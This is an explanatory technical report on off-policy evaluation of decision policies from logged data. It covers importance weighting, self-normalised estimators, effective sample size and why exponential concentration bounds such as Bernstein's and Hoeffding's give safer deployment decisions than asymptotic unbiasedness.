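# Why new policies are judged from logged data by high-probability bounds rather than by asymptotic unbiasedness

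## What does it mean to judge a new policy from old data?

Off-policy evaluation estimates how well a decision rule would perform, using records that a different rule produced. People use it when trying out the new rule is slow, expensive or risky, as in advertising, recommendation and medicine. A simple example is a website with one advertising slot. For each visit, the site picks an advertisement partly at random and records the information it had about the visitor, which advertisement it showed, the probability of picking that advertisement, and whether the visitor clicked. An engineer later proposes a different rule for picking advertisements and wants to estimate, from this log alone, how many clicks it would bring.

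The information about the visitor is the context $x$, the advertisement is the action $a$, and the click is the reward, 1 or 0 (rewards below always lie between 0 and 1). A policy gives each action a probability in each context. The behaviour policy $\pi_b$ was running when the site made the log, and the target policy $\pi$ is the engineer's proposal. Write $r(x,a)$ for the average reward of action $a$ in context $x$. The value of the target policy is the reward it would earn on average if deployed:

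$$v(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{X}\Big[\sum_a \pi(a\mid X)\,r(X,a)\Big].$$

Lefortier, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods*, released such logs for over 103 million banner impressions from the advertising company Criteo. Each impression comes with the products that Criteo's system drew at random for the banner, the probability of that draw, and any clicks.

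Advertising companies want such estimates before a launch so that they can catch a bad model before users see it, and narrow a long list of candidates when there is room for only a few live experiments (Malmir, Radwan and colleagues, 2026). *Beyond IPS*, the paper from Meta that gives these reasons, also describes a serious obstacle to the method below, which needs the probability of showing the advertisement that finally appears. In a large advertising system, auctions, filters and business rules act on the ranking model's output, and typically nobody logs that probability or can even define it.

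### Reweighting the log

Averaging the clicks in the log gives the value of the old policy, which nobody asked for. The log has too many of the actions the old policy favoured and too few of those the new one would favour. The repair is to multiply each reward by an importance weight, the probability of the logged action under the target policy divided by its probability under the behaviour policy:

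$$W_i=\frac{\pi(A_i\mid X_i)}{\pi_b(A_i\mid X_i)},\qquad \hat v_{\mathrm{IW}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n W_iR_i .$$

This is the importance-weighted estimate, which many papers call inverse propensity scoring. Two lines show why it works:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}[WR]=\mathbb{E}_{X}\Big[\sum_a \pi_b(a\mid X)\,\frac{\pi(a\mid X)}{\pi_b(a\mid X)}\,r(X,a)\Big]$$

$$=\mathbb{E}_{X}\Big[\sum_a \pi(a\mid X)\,r(X,a)\Big]=v(\pi).$$

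The behaviour policy's probability cancels, so each term in the average has expectation $v(\pi)$. The average therefore has the same expectation, however many records the log contains.

For example, suppose that phone visitors click advertisement A 10% of the time and B 30% of the time. The old policy shows them A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, and the new policy reverses these probabilities. The new policy's value on phones is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.26. In the log, a click on A has weight 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and a click on B has weight 0.8/0.2 = 4, so the average weighted click is 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 4 × 0.3, which is also 0.26.

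The derivation uses the same $r(x,a)$ under both policies. This assumes that visitors respond to an advertisement in the same way whichever policy chose it, and that they do not change their habits because the policy has changed.

It also divides by $\pi_b(a\mid x)$, which must be positive wherever $\pi(a\mid x)$ is positive, a condition called overlap. *Effective Evaluation using Logged Bandit Feedback from Multiple Loggers* (2017) calls it support and points out that a site can ensure it by keeping every action's probability above some small floor. Without overlap, the estimate is wrong and more data cannot correct it. If the old policy had never shown B on phones, every phone record would show A with weight 0.2/1 = 0.2, and the estimate would settle at 0.02 instead of 0.26 because the log would contain none of the clicks that B would have earned.

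Overlap therefore has to come from randomisation agreed in advance. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012) describes an experiment at Microsoft's search engine Bing that randomised the "reserves", which decide whether an advertisement appears prominently or in the sidebar. The system multiplied them by a random number with mean 1, which fell between 0.52 and 1.74 in 95% of cases. This slightly raised the number of prominent advertisements per page but made no significant difference to clicks or revenue. The team used 22 million result pages, collected over five weeks, to estimate what other reserves would have produced, with the largest weights cut off. The estimates closely matched measurements from a separate slice of live traffic with reserves about 18% lower, but the intervals around the estimates widened sharply for settings outside the range that the random multiplier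 had covered.

### Six records, worked through

The phone probabilities are the same as above. On desktops, the old policy shows A and B equally often, and the new policy shows A with probability 0.75. Here is a log of six visits.

| Record | Visitor | Shown | Probability, behaviour policy | Probability, target policy | Weight | Click | Weight × click |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | phone | A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
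| 2 | phone | A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | phone | B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | desktop | A | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | desktop | B | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 6 | phone | A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | | | 6.75 | 2 | 4.5 |

The raw click rate is 2/6, or 0.33. The importance-weighted estimate is 4.5/6, or 0.75. Nearly all of that comes from record 3. If that visitor had not clicked, the estimate would have been 0.08. If record 1 had been another phone visitor who saw B and clicked, the estimate would have been 8.5/6, or 1.42, even though a click rate cannot exceed 1.

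The self-normalised estimate avoids that absurdity. It divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records:

$$\hat v_{\mathrm{SN}}=\frac{\sum_i W_iR_i}{\sum_i W_i}.$$

For the six records, this gives 4.5/6.75 = 0.67. The estimate is a weighted average of the rewards, so it always lies within their range.

Dividing by the sum of the weights makes the estimate biased. With a single record the weight cancels and the estimate is just that record's reward, so on average it equals the value of the old policy. For the phone visitors above, that value is 0.14, while the new policy's true value is 0.26. The expected estimate rises to 0.168 with two records, 0.240 with ten and about 0.259 with a hundred. (If no logged action has any probability under the target policy, the weights sum to zero and the estimate is undefined.) *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and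 Robert, 2018) reports that the bias typically shrinks like $1/n$, so its square soon becomes negligible beside the variance, which also shrinks like $1/n$, but that the bias may be far from negligible at small or moderate sample sizes.

How much did those six records really contribute? The usual answer is the effective sample size,

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_i W_i\big)^2}{\sum_i W_i^2},$$

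which here is 45.56/18.69, or about 2.4. Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues (2021), in *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting*, explain how to read it: the self-normalised estimate is about as good as one from $n_{\mathrm{eff}}$ records that the target policy itself had produced. When the two policies coincide, all weights equal 1 and $n_{\mathrm{eff}}=n$.

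The usual formula for effective sample size is a rule of thumb, and it is less reliable than its popularity suggests. The exact effective sample size is $n$ times the variance of an average over $n$ records from the target policy, divided by the variance of the self-normalised estimate. Neither variance can normally be computed. Elvira and colleagues retrace the approximations used to derive the formula from this definition, and they doubt that the result is even a reasonable approximation. The formula always gives a value between 1 and $n$, so it cannot show when the variance is infinite. It also ignores the rewards, although the same weights can give a good estimate for one reward and a terrible one for another.

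The effective sample size may not reveal missing overlap at all. In the log where the old policy never showed B on phones, every phone record has weight 0.2. Because these weights are equal, the effective sample size of the phone records equals their number, yet the self-normalised estimate converges to 0.10 when the true value is 0.26. Checking the average weight does reveal the problem. Under overlap the weights average 1 in expectation, by the same cancellation as before with the reward set to 1, but in this log they average 0.2. Lefortier and colleagues ran this check on the Criteo data.

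### Unbiased, consistent, or true at this sample size

People often confuse four statements about an estimate or a bound. Below, $\hat v_n$ is an estimate from $n$ records, $L_n$ is a lower bound computed from the same records, and $v$ is the true value.

| Property | What it states |
|---|---|
| Unbiased | $\mathbb{E}[\hat v_n]=v$ at every $n$ |
| Asymptotically unbiased | $\mathbb{E}[\hat v_n]\to v$ as $n$ grows without limit |
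| Consistent | for any margin $\varepsilon>0$, $P(\lvert\hat v_n-v\rvert>\varepsilon)\to0$ as $n$ grows |
| True with probability at least $1-\delta$ | $P(L_n\le v)\ge1-\delta$ at the $n$ actually in hand |

An unbiased estimate is correct on average over all the logs that might have arisen, but it can vary by any amount around that average. For example, $W_1R_1$ is unbiased, but it uses only the first record and so never improves as the log grows. A consistent estimate does approach the true value $v$, but consistency doesn't guarantee a good estimate at any particular sample size. Consistency also doesn't imply asymptotic unbiasedness. Suppose an estimate is too high by $n$ with probability $1/n$ and otherwise equals $v$. It is consistent, but its bias is always 1. The self-normalised estimate avoids this problem because it always lies within the range of the rewards. Under overlap, it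 is consistent and asymptotically unbiased, though it is still biased in finite samples.

An unbiased estimate can be less accurate than a biased one on a particular log. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, works out every weight in a log of twelve engine-maintenance histories, each four decisions long, where a history's weight is the product of its four single-decision weights. Only one history has a positive weight, and that weight is 16. The true value is 2.05, the unbiased estimate is 2.97, and the self-normalised estimate, which is biased, is 2.22. This example doesn't show which estimator is better in general, and the order might be reversed on another log, but the person judging the policy also has only one log.

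The last row of the table is a finite-sample guarantee, and it differs in kind from the other three, being a claim about a bound at a stated number of records. Textbook confidence intervals usually do not have it. They rest on the central limit theorem, which says that averages become approximately normal as $n$ grows, so their stated probability is exact only in the limit. Sakhi, Aouali and colleagues (2024), in *Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning*, sort earlier bounds into asymptotic and finite-sample ones along this line. (They count costs instead of rewards, so their upper bounds on cost are lower bounds on value.)

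The gap can persist even in a very large log. Lefortier and colleagues computed the average weight, which should be 1, for a policy that fills Criteo's banners uniformly at random. They found 0.982 ± 0.012 for banners with one product and 0.931 ± 0.048 for banners with two, using 99% intervals under the normal approximation. Neither interval reaches 1, even though these slices held 21 million and 35 million impressions. Wrongly logged probabilities, which the check is meant to detect, could also produce a shortfall. But the team had already warned that the normal approximation probably fails where some logged probabilities are tiny relative to the size of the sample. It called the intervals unreliable for banners with three or more products and target policies far from the old one.

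A finite-sample guarantee is not enough either. With rewards between 0 and 1, the lower bound $L_n=0$ is true for every policy and every log, but it is useless for making decisions. A useful bound must hold with the stated probability and be close to the policy's true value.

### What the failure probability counts

The failure probability $\delta$ is a property of the procedure that turns logs into bounds. Suppose $\delta=0.05$ and the same week could be repeated a thousand times, with the same behaviour policy and population but different visitors and random draws. Each repetition would produce a log, and each log would give a lower bound on the target policy's value, which stays fixed throughout. The guarantee is that, on average, at most fifty of the thousand bounds would be above that value.

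A degree of belief about a particular policy requires a prior opinion about policies, and $\delta$ does not supply one. A bound of, say, 0.31 from the one real log therefore does not imply that the policy has a 95% chance of earning at least 0.31. For example, suppose a procedure ignores the log and reports 0 with probability 0.95 and 1 with probability 0.05. It satisfies the guarantee for every policy, yet when it reports 1, the bound is clearly false unless every visitor would click.

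The frequency is still useful to anyone who makes such decisions repeatedly. A company that computes 200 bounds at $\delta=0.05$, each for a policy it fixed before looking at the log, should expect at most ten to be false.

If far fewer than ten turn out false, the bounds are conservative, because they are true more often than promised and hence wider than they need to be. Researchers also call a policy "conservative" when it stays close to the behaviour policy. Either can hold without the other. The bound $L_n=0$ is as conservative as a bound can be, even when the target policy is very different from the behaviour policy, and a small change to the behaviour policy can have a bound with no slack. From here on, this report uses "conservative" only for bounds and describes the other kind of policy as "close to the behaviour policy".

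## Why is an unbiased estimate not enough to deploy on?

A team deciding whether to deploy a policy has only one log. An unbiased estimator's errors cancel on average over all the logs that might have been collected, but the estimate from that one log can still be far from the policy's true value.

Deploying a bad policy also tends to be a worse mistake than holding back a good one. If the team waits although the new policy is better, it misses the improvement for a while, but the current policy performs as well as before. A bad policy, however, can do irreversible damage. For example, a poor policy for a manufacturing robot may slow production, wreck the robot or injure people working near it (Hanna, Stone and Niekum, 2017, *Bootstrapping with Models*).

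Waiting for more data often does less harm than deploying a bad policy. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) used a simulator trained on data from a Fortune 50 company's website. It took 2 million simulated visitor histories to show with 95% confidence that a new advertising policy beat the old one. The real site had hundreds of thousands of visitors a day, so collecting that many histories would take days or a couple of weeks.

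This imbalance can reverse. If a site can withdraw a bad policy within the hour, a month's delay may well do more harm than a failed launch. The team can then tolerate a higher chance of error, but it still has to know that chance, which it can't learn from unbiasedness alone.

### An action that the log almost never contains

Suppose the current policy earns 0.6 per visit. The target policy always takes one particular action, which the behaviour policy takes with probability 0.001. That action pays 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, so the target policy's value is 0.5 and deploying it would be a mistake. Every record of the rare action has weight 1/0.001 = 1,000, and every other record has weight 0. If a log of 500 records contains $k$ successes of the rare action, the importance-weighted estimate is

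$$\hat v_{\mathrm{IW}}=\frac{1000\,k}{500}=2k.$$

Each record is such a success with probability 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0005, so $k$ averages 0.25 and the estimate averages 0.5, as unbiasedness requires. But no single log of this size can produce an estimate near 0.5. The probability of seeing no success is $0.9995^{500}$, so the estimate is 0 in about 78% of logs and 2 or more in the other 22%. A team that deploys whenever the estimate exceeds 0.6 would deploy a worse policy about 22% of the time.

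Even a company that makes many such decisions can't rely on the errors cancelling, because they cancel across all its estimates but not across the ones that lead to deployment. Among the logs that lead to deployment, the estimate averages 0.5/0.22, or about 2.3. The zeros that balance those overestimates come from the logs after which the company deployed nothing.

An engineer would of course notice that a click rate of 2 is impossible. Unfortunately, a larger log makes the estimate believable long before it makes it accurate:

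| Records | Average number of successes | Estimate from $k$ successes | Chance that the estimate beats 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.25 | $2k$ | 22% |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | $k$ | 39% |
| 1,600 | 0.8 | $0.625k$ | 55% |
| 50,000 | 25 | $0.02k$ | 14% |
| 200,000 | 100 | $0.005k$ | 2% |

With 1,600 records, a single success gives an estimate of 0.625. That looks like a modest, plausible improvement, and the team makes the wrong decision more often than the right one. The effective sample size would give some warning, because in this example it equals the number of times the rare action appears in the log, but it would not tell the team how large an error to allow for.

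The example is artificial, but the same behaviour occurs in problems that are not degenerate. *Importance Sampling for Fair Policy Selection*, by Doroudi, Thomas and Brunskill, simulates a chain of ten positions. Moving left earns a reward of 1 and leads back to the start. Moving right earns nothing until the last position, where every further move right earns 10. The behaviour policy moves left or right with equal probability for 200 steps. One target policy moves left 99% of the time and the other moves right 99% of the time, so they are equally far from the behaviour policy, but the second is clearly better. With 1,000 logged histories, the importance-weighted estimate was higher for the worse policy about 60% of the time, and the self-normalised estimate was higher for it about 95% of the time. The behaviour policy seldom produces the sequences that lead to large rewards, so most logs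 contain too few of them.

*Effects of sampling skewness of the importance-weighted risk estimator on model selection* (Kouw and Loog, 2018) reports a similar skew in supervised learning, where importance weights were used to estimate a model's risk (its expected loss) from a small, unrepresentative sample. Most datasets gave an overestimate, and a few gave a large underestimate. Tuning a model by these estimates would therefore usually give the wrong amount of regularisation, even though the estimator is unbiased.

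### Twenty candidates instead of one

Teams usually evaluate more than one policy. Suppose there are 20 candidates, each of which always takes its own rare action, with the same probabilities as before. Each has value 0.5, so the right decision is to keep the current policy. Each record has a 20 × 0.0005 = 0.01 probability of containing a success for one of the candidates. The probability that a log of 500 records contains no such success is $0.99^{500}$, or 0.7%. In the other 99.3% of logs, at least one candidate appears to beat the current policy.

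The chance that at least one of the 20 looks better falls slowly as the log grows. It is still about 95% with 50,000 records and about 37% with 200,000.

The trouble comes from taking the maximum. Write $\hat v_j$ for the estimate of candidate $j$ and $v_j$ for its value. The highest estimate is at least as high as any particular one, so its average is too:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_j \hat v_j\big]\;\ge\;\max_j \mathbb{E}[\hat v_j]\;=\;\max_j v_j .$$

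Even if every estimate is unbiased, the highest of them is biased upwards unless the same candidate always has the highest estimate. In the example with 500 records, the highest of the 20 estimates averages about 2.9, nearly six times the value of any policy in the set. Kuzborskij and colleagues warn that choosing the candidate with the highest estimate "may lead to dramatic losses".

Rawat measured such losses in a simulated market where a firm offers discounts to 40 consumers in turn. The firm has six candidate policies, whose true values span a range of 0.34, and a log of 500 histories in which it drew every discount uniformly at random. The log is about as well randomised as it could be, since the firm tried every action often and knows every probability exactly. An unbiased importance-weighted estimator still ranked the candidates badly. Over ten simulated logs, its estimates had an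 average rank correlation of −0.30 with the true values, and the chosen policy fell short of the best one by 0.27 on average. A candidate picked at random would have fallen short by about 0.20. For most candidates, the effective sample size was around 2 out of 500.

Sakhi and colleagues ran a comparable test on several datasets. When they chose a policy by its importance-weighted or self-normalised estimate, it was sometimes worse than the policy that had produced the log, especially when the log was small. They never ended up with a worse policy when they chose by their own high-probability bound.

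Training a policy to maximise its estimated value also selects a policy by its estimate, but from a far larger set of candidates. YouTube trains recommendation policies on logs with a cap on the importance weights, and Rawat reports that a live metric worsened by 0.5% when the company loosened the cap. This fits the pattern, since a looser cap reduces bias but increases variance, though one change in one metric can't establish the cause.

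### What happens in the limit

Asymptotic unbiasedness does not imply that an estimate converges to the true value as the log grows. For the rare action, the first-record estimator $W_1R_1$ equals 0 with probability 0.9995 and 1,000 with probability 0.0005, whether the log has ten records or ten million. Judged only by bias, this estimator is as good as the average over the whole log.

Convergence requires the spread of the estimate to shrink as well. For an average of independent terms with a finite variance $\sigma^2=\mathrm{Var}(WR)$, the spread does shrink, and the central limit theorem also gives the shape of the error:

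$$\frac{\sqrt n\,(\hat v_{\mathrm{IW}}-v)}{\sigma}\;\longrightarrow\;N(0,1).$$

The typical error is about $\sigma/\sqrt n$, and a normal table gives the probability that the error exceeds any given multiple of that. Replacing $\sigma$ with $\hat\sigma$, the standard deviation in the log, gives the usual 95% interval, $\hat v_{\mathrm{IW}}\pm1.96\,\hat\sigma/\sqrt n$. Such intervals can work well when the weights are not extreme. In one of Rawat's simulations, with eight decisions per history and 1,000 histories, they contained the true value about 95% of the time.

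The theorem needs a finite variance, and overlap does not guarantee one. Let the context $x$ be uniform between 0 and 1, and let the behaviour policy take some action with probability $x$ while the target policy always takes it. The behaviour policy takes the action with positive probability at every $x$ above 0, but

$$\mathbb{E}[W^2]=\int_0^1 x\cdot\frac{1}{x^2}\,dx=\int_0^1\frac{dx}{x}=\infty .$$

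If the action pays off equally often in every context, $WR$ has infinite variance and the theorem does not apply. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* points out that a very large but finite variance is also a problem, because convergence may be too slow to justify the intervals.

*Imitation-Regularized Offline Learning* (2019) examined the weights for evaluating a uniformly random policy on Criteo's advertising logs, using a subsampling method that does not assume errors shrink like $1/\sqrt n$. Without a cap on the weights, the errors appeared to shrink more slowly than that. Halving the error takes four times as many records at the usual $1/\sqrt n$ rate, but would take sixteen times as many if errors shrank like $n^{-1/4}$.

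### Why no sample size is safe for the normal approximation

If all we know is that overlap holds, no number of records is enough to guarantee that the normal approximation is good. For any $n$, consider an action that the behaviour policy takes with probability $1/(2n)$ and that again gives a reward of 1 half the time. Its weight is $2n$, the estimate is again $2k$, and the chance of no success is again about 78%. The example above is the case $n=500$. With a million records and an action of probability one in two million, the estimate has practically the same distribution. The central limit theorem holds for each fixed pair of policies as $n$ grows, but the number of records needed for a good approximation depends on the pair. To set a minimum that works for every pair, we would need further information, such as a limit on how large the weights can be.

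In the rare-action example, 78% of logs contain no success. Every weighted reward in those logs is 0, so their standard deviation is 0 and the normal "95% interval" is the single point 0. In the other logs, the interval is almost always wide enough to contain the true value, 0.5. The interval therefore contains the true value about 22% of the time.

These failures all lie on the same side, and whether they do harm depends on what the log records. When it records successes, the normal approximation gives a lower limit that is far too low, if anything. After one success, the one-sided 95% limit is 2 − 1.64 × 2, or about −1.3, and nobody would deploy on that. Suppose instead that the log records complaints, and that the new policy would draw them from 50% of visitors while the current one draws them from 40%. With the same probabilities as before, 78% of logs show no complaints about the rare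 action, so the estimated complaint rate and its upper limit are both 0. A team that deploys when the upper limit is below 0.4 would therefore deploy the worse policy 78% of the time, while believing it had allowed for uncertainty.

Further analysis of the log cannot fix this, because the missing information is about events the log does not contain. Thomas and colleagues show how much can be missing using a simplified version of "mountain car", a standard test problem in which an underpowered car has to get up a hill. In 100,000 simulated histories, the average weighted return was 0.191 and the largest was about 316. The lowest upper limit they could establish for a single weighted return was about $10^{9.4}$, or 2.5 billion. If a return of that size occurred once in ten billion histories, it would add 0.25 to the true value, and a sample of 100,000 would almost certainly not contain it.

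Rawat gives a case where the estimated variance was badly wrong. In a simulation, the exact variance of the weights was roughly 80,000 times larger for histories of 64 decisions than for histories of 32. But the variance estimated from 100,000 simulated episodes was smaller for 64 decisions than for 32.

Small-sample corrections don't solve the problem either. *PERRY* (2025) builds intervals from logged histories and synthetic ones produced by a generative model. It proves that their coverage is at least the nominal level as the sample sizes go to infinity, even if the generative model is wrong. For small samples, it suggests replacing the normal distribution with Student's t, which accounts for uncertainty about the standard deviation when the data are roughly normal but doesn't address skewness. With 500 records, this raises the multiplier from 1.960 to 1.965. If the standard deviation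 in the log is 0, the interval has zero width whatever the multiplier.

### What unbiasedness and efficiency are good for

Unbiasedness is still valuable because it rules out errors that no amount of data would fix. The main alternative to weighting is to fit a model of how the world responds and then simulate the new policy in it. Hanna and colleagues show that if the true dynamics lie outside the class of models considered, the estimate converges to the wrong value as the log grows. Doroudi and colleagues add that comparing policies with such a model may favour the wrong one even with infinite data.

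How much this matters depends on the size of the log. Rawat compared a deliberately wrong model with an unbiased importance-weighted estimator in a simulated home-visiting programme with 16 decisions per family and 500 logged histories. The model had a bias of 0.38 and a root-mean-square error of 0.41, while the unbiased estimator had a root-mean-square error of 1.14. The wrong model is clearly more accurate at this size. But the unbiased estimator's error shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ in the number of histories $n$, while the model's bias stays the same, so the unbiased estimator should overtake it at around 5,000 histories.

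Bias is also harder to detect than variance. The spread of the weighted rewards gives a rough measure of variance, but measuring bias requires comparing the estimate with the true value, which is unknown. *Adaptive Estimator Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2020) therefore proposes a way to choose among estimators without assuming that the user can estimate their bias or bound it sharply. The difficulty of detecting bias is a good reason to start from an unbiased estimator, but it is a weaker reason when the weights are very skewed, because the log may then misrepresent the variance too.

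Asymptotic efficiency theory goes further and identifies the smallest variance that an estimator can achieve in large samples. Write $v(\pi\mid X)$ for the average reward of the target policy in context $X$. Rawat gives the bound for a single decision, which in the notation used here is

$$\frac1n\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[W^2\,\mathrm{Var}(R\mid X,A)\big]+\mathrm{Var}\big(v(\pi\mid X)\big)\Big).$$

The first term is the noise in the rewards, amplified by the squared weights, and the second is the variation between contexts. A doubly robust estimator predicts the reward from a fitted model, then uses importance weights to correct the prediction errors. It reaches this bound if its fitted parts become accurate quickly enough. An estimator that assumes a particular parametric model can do even better if the assumption is true.

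This theory is useful for comparing estimators and planning how much data to collect. In the rare-action example, there is no variation between contexts, and the first term is 0.001 × 1,000² × 0.25 = 250. The corresponding figure for the importance-weighted estimate is about 500, so in large samples an efficient estimator needs half as many records for the same accuracy. To bring the standard error down to 0.05, half the gap between the two policies, an efficient estimator needs about 100,000 records and the importance-weighted estimate needs about 200,000. A team can therefore see in advance that a log of 500 records is too small to distinguish the two policies, whichever standard estimator it uses.

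The theory does not give the chance of a mistake at 500 records. In this example, the self-normalised estimate is efficient because it is the success rate among the logged uses of the rare action. It is undefined in the 61% of logs that contain no such uses. It exceeds 0.6 in about 18% of logs, compared with 22% for the importance-weighted estimate, so halving the large-sample variance reduces the risk of deploying the worse policy only slightly.

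## What does exponential concentration give that a variance bound does not?

A small variance limits the chance of a large error, and a team can turn that limit into a lower bound on a policy's value. But a guarantee based on variance alone needs a number of records proportional to $1/\delta$, where $\delta$ is the failure probability, while an exponential bound needs a number that grows with $\log(1/\delta)$. The difference is modest for one policy at $\delta=0.05$ but very large for a thousand candidate policies.

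### Three kinds of concentration

An estimate is concentrated if it is unlikely to fall far from the true value. Metelli, Russo and Restelli (2025), in *Minimax off-policy evaluation and learning with subgaussian and differentiable importance weighting*, classify estimators by the error limit $g(n,\delta)$ they satisfy, where

$$P\big(\lvert\hat v_n-v\rvert\le g(n,\delta)\big)\ge1-\delta$$

for every $\delta$ below some maximum. The exponents $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ below are positive, and the sizes leave out constants that may depend on the policies.

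| Kind of concentration | Size of $g(n,\delta)$ | Standard example |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomial | $1/(n^{\beta_1}\delta^{\beta_2})$ | Chebyshev's inequality, with both exponents 1/2 |
| Exponential | $(\log(1/\delta))^{\beta_2}/n^{\beta_1}$ | Bernstein's inequality |
| Sub-Gaussian | $\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/n}$ | Hoeffding's inequality |

Sub-Gaussian concentration is exponential concentration with both exponents equal to 1/2. It gets its name because an average of normal (Gaussian) variables has errors of this size. Lowering $\delta$ from 0.05 to 0.0005 makes Chebyshev's limit ten times as wide, but a sub-Gaussian limit only 1.6 times as wide.

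The definition lets the estimator depend on the failure probability $\delta$. Some estimators reach the sub-Gaussian rate only when they are tuned to the desired $\delta$.

### What the variance alone guarantees

A lower bound on a policy's value fails only when we overestimate the value by more than the margin we subtract from the estimate. The relevant inequality is therefore Cantelli's, the one-sided version of Chebyshev's.

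Let $D=\hat v_{\mathrm{IW}}-v$ be the error of the importance-weighted estimate. It has mean 0 and variance $s^2=\sigma^2/n$, where $\sigma^2=\mathrm{Var}(WR)$. The derivation starts from Markov's inequality: a quantity $Z$ that is never negative reaches a level $c>0$ with probability at most $\mathbb{E}[Z]/c$, since otherwise its average would be higher than it is. For any $t>0$, an error $D\ge\varepsilon$ implies $(D+t)^2\ge(\varepsilon+t)^2$, so

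$$P(D\ge\varepsilon)\le\frac{\mathbb{E}[(D+t)^2]}{(\varepsilon+t)^2}=\frac{s^2+t^2}{(\varepsilon+t)^2}.$$

This holds for every $t$, and the choice $t=s^2/\varepsilon$ makes the right-hand side smallest:

$$P(D\ge\varepsilon)\le\frac{s^2}{s^2+\varepsilon^2}.$$

Replacing $s^2$ with $\sigma^2/n$ and setting the right-hand side equal to $\delta$ gives the number of records that guarantees an error below $\varepsilon$:

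$$n=\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

At $\delta=0.05$, that is 19 times $\sigma^2/\varepsilon^2$.

Cantelli's inequality cannot be improved without knowing more about the error than its variance. An error that equals $\varepsilon$ with probability $\delta$ and $-\delta\varepsilon/(1-\delta)$ otherwise has mean 0 and satisfies the inequality with equality. The rare action in the previous section produces similar errors, which are usually slightly negative and occasionally large and positive.

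### Chernoff's argument

Chernoff's argument uses an exponential where Cantelli's uses a square. For any $\lambda>0$, Markov's inequality gives

$$P(D\ge\varepsilon)=P\big(e^{\lambda D}\ge e^{\lambda\varepsilon}\big)\le e^{-\lambda\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda D}\big].$$

The error $D$ is the average of $n$ independent terms distributed like $Y=WR-v$. Write $\lambda=ns$. The exponential of a sum is a product, and the expectation of a product of independent terms is the product of their expectations, so

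$$P(D\ge\varepsilon)\le\Big(e^{-s\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}\big[e^{sY}\big]\Big)^n.$$

If the quantity in brackets is below 1, each additional record multiplies the bound by that quantity again. In Cantelli's inequality, an additional record only reduces the variance slightly.

It remains to limit $\mathbb{E}[e^{sY}]$. A normal variable with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$ has $\mathbb{E}[e^{sY}]=e^{s^2\sigma^2/2}$. Suppose that $Y$ does no worse than this for any $s>0$. The exponent is then at most $n(-s\varepsilon+s^2\sigma^2/2)$, which is smallest at $s=\varepsilon/\sigma^2$, and

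$$P(D\ge\varepsilon)\le\exp\Big(-\frac{n\varepsilon^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big),\qquad n=2\ln(1/\delta)\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

At $\delta=0.05$, that is about 6 times $\sigma^2/\varepsilon^2$.

The assumption about $\mathbb{E}[e^{sY}]$ is strong for importance-weighted rewards. Any variable whose values span a range $b$ satisfies it with $b^2/4$ in place of $\sigma^2$, which gives Hoeffding's inequality. But the weighted rewards of the rare action run from 0 to 1,000, so $b^2/4$ is 250,000 while the true variance is about 500. Hoeffding's inequality therefore requires 500 times as many records as the formula with the true variance, and far more than Cantelli's inequality does.

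Bernstein's inequality uses both the variance and the range. If $Y$ never exceeds $b$, then for $0<s<3/b$

$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{sY}\big]\le\exp\Big(\frac{s^2\sigma^2}{2(1-sb/3)}\Big).$$

The reason is that $(e^{sy}-1-sy)/y^2$ increases with $y$, so its value at $y=b$ limits it everywhere. Substituting this into Chernoff's argument, with $s=\varepsilon/(\sigma^2+b\varepsilon/3)$, gives

$$P(D\ge\varepsilon)\le\exp\Big(-\frac{n\varepsilon^2}{2(\sigma^2+b\varepsilon/3)}\Big),$$

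$$n=2\ln(1/\delta)\Big(\frac{\sigma^2}{\varepsilon^2}+\frac{b}{3\varepsilon}\Big).$$

The first term in the brackets is the sub-Gaussian requirement, and the second is the extra amount needed to account for the largest possible weighted reward. For the rare action with $\varepsilon=0.1$, the first term is about 50,000 and the second about 3,300, so the second adds little.

Chernoff's argument sometimes gives no useful bound. In the earlier example where the behaviour policy takes an action with probability $x$, with $x$ uniform between 0 and 1, the weight exceeds a large number $t$ with probability $1/(2t^2)$. That tail is so heavy that $\mathbb{E}[e^{sW}]$ is infinite for every $s>0$.

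### A thousand candidates

A team with $m$ candidates wants all $m$ lower bounds to be true at once, because it may deploy any of them. The union bound tells it how to arrange this. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, so if each bound fails with probability at most $\delta/m$, then

$$P(\text{at least one bound fails})\le m\cdot\frac{\delta}{m}=\delta.$$

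The events need not be independent, which is essential here because all the bounds come from the same log and tend to fail together. But the team has to fix the list of candidates before it looks at the log.

The table gives the number of records needed, in units of $\sigma^2/\varepsilon^2$, for a total failure probability of 0.05. The last column uses the normal approximation, which does not guarantee that failure probability.

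| Candidates | $\delta$ for each bound | Cantelli | Sub-Gaussian | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 19 | 6.0 | 2.7 |
| 20 | 0.0025 | 399 | 12.0 | 7.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.00005 | 19,999 | 19.8 | 15.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00000005 | 20 million | 33.6 | 28.4 |

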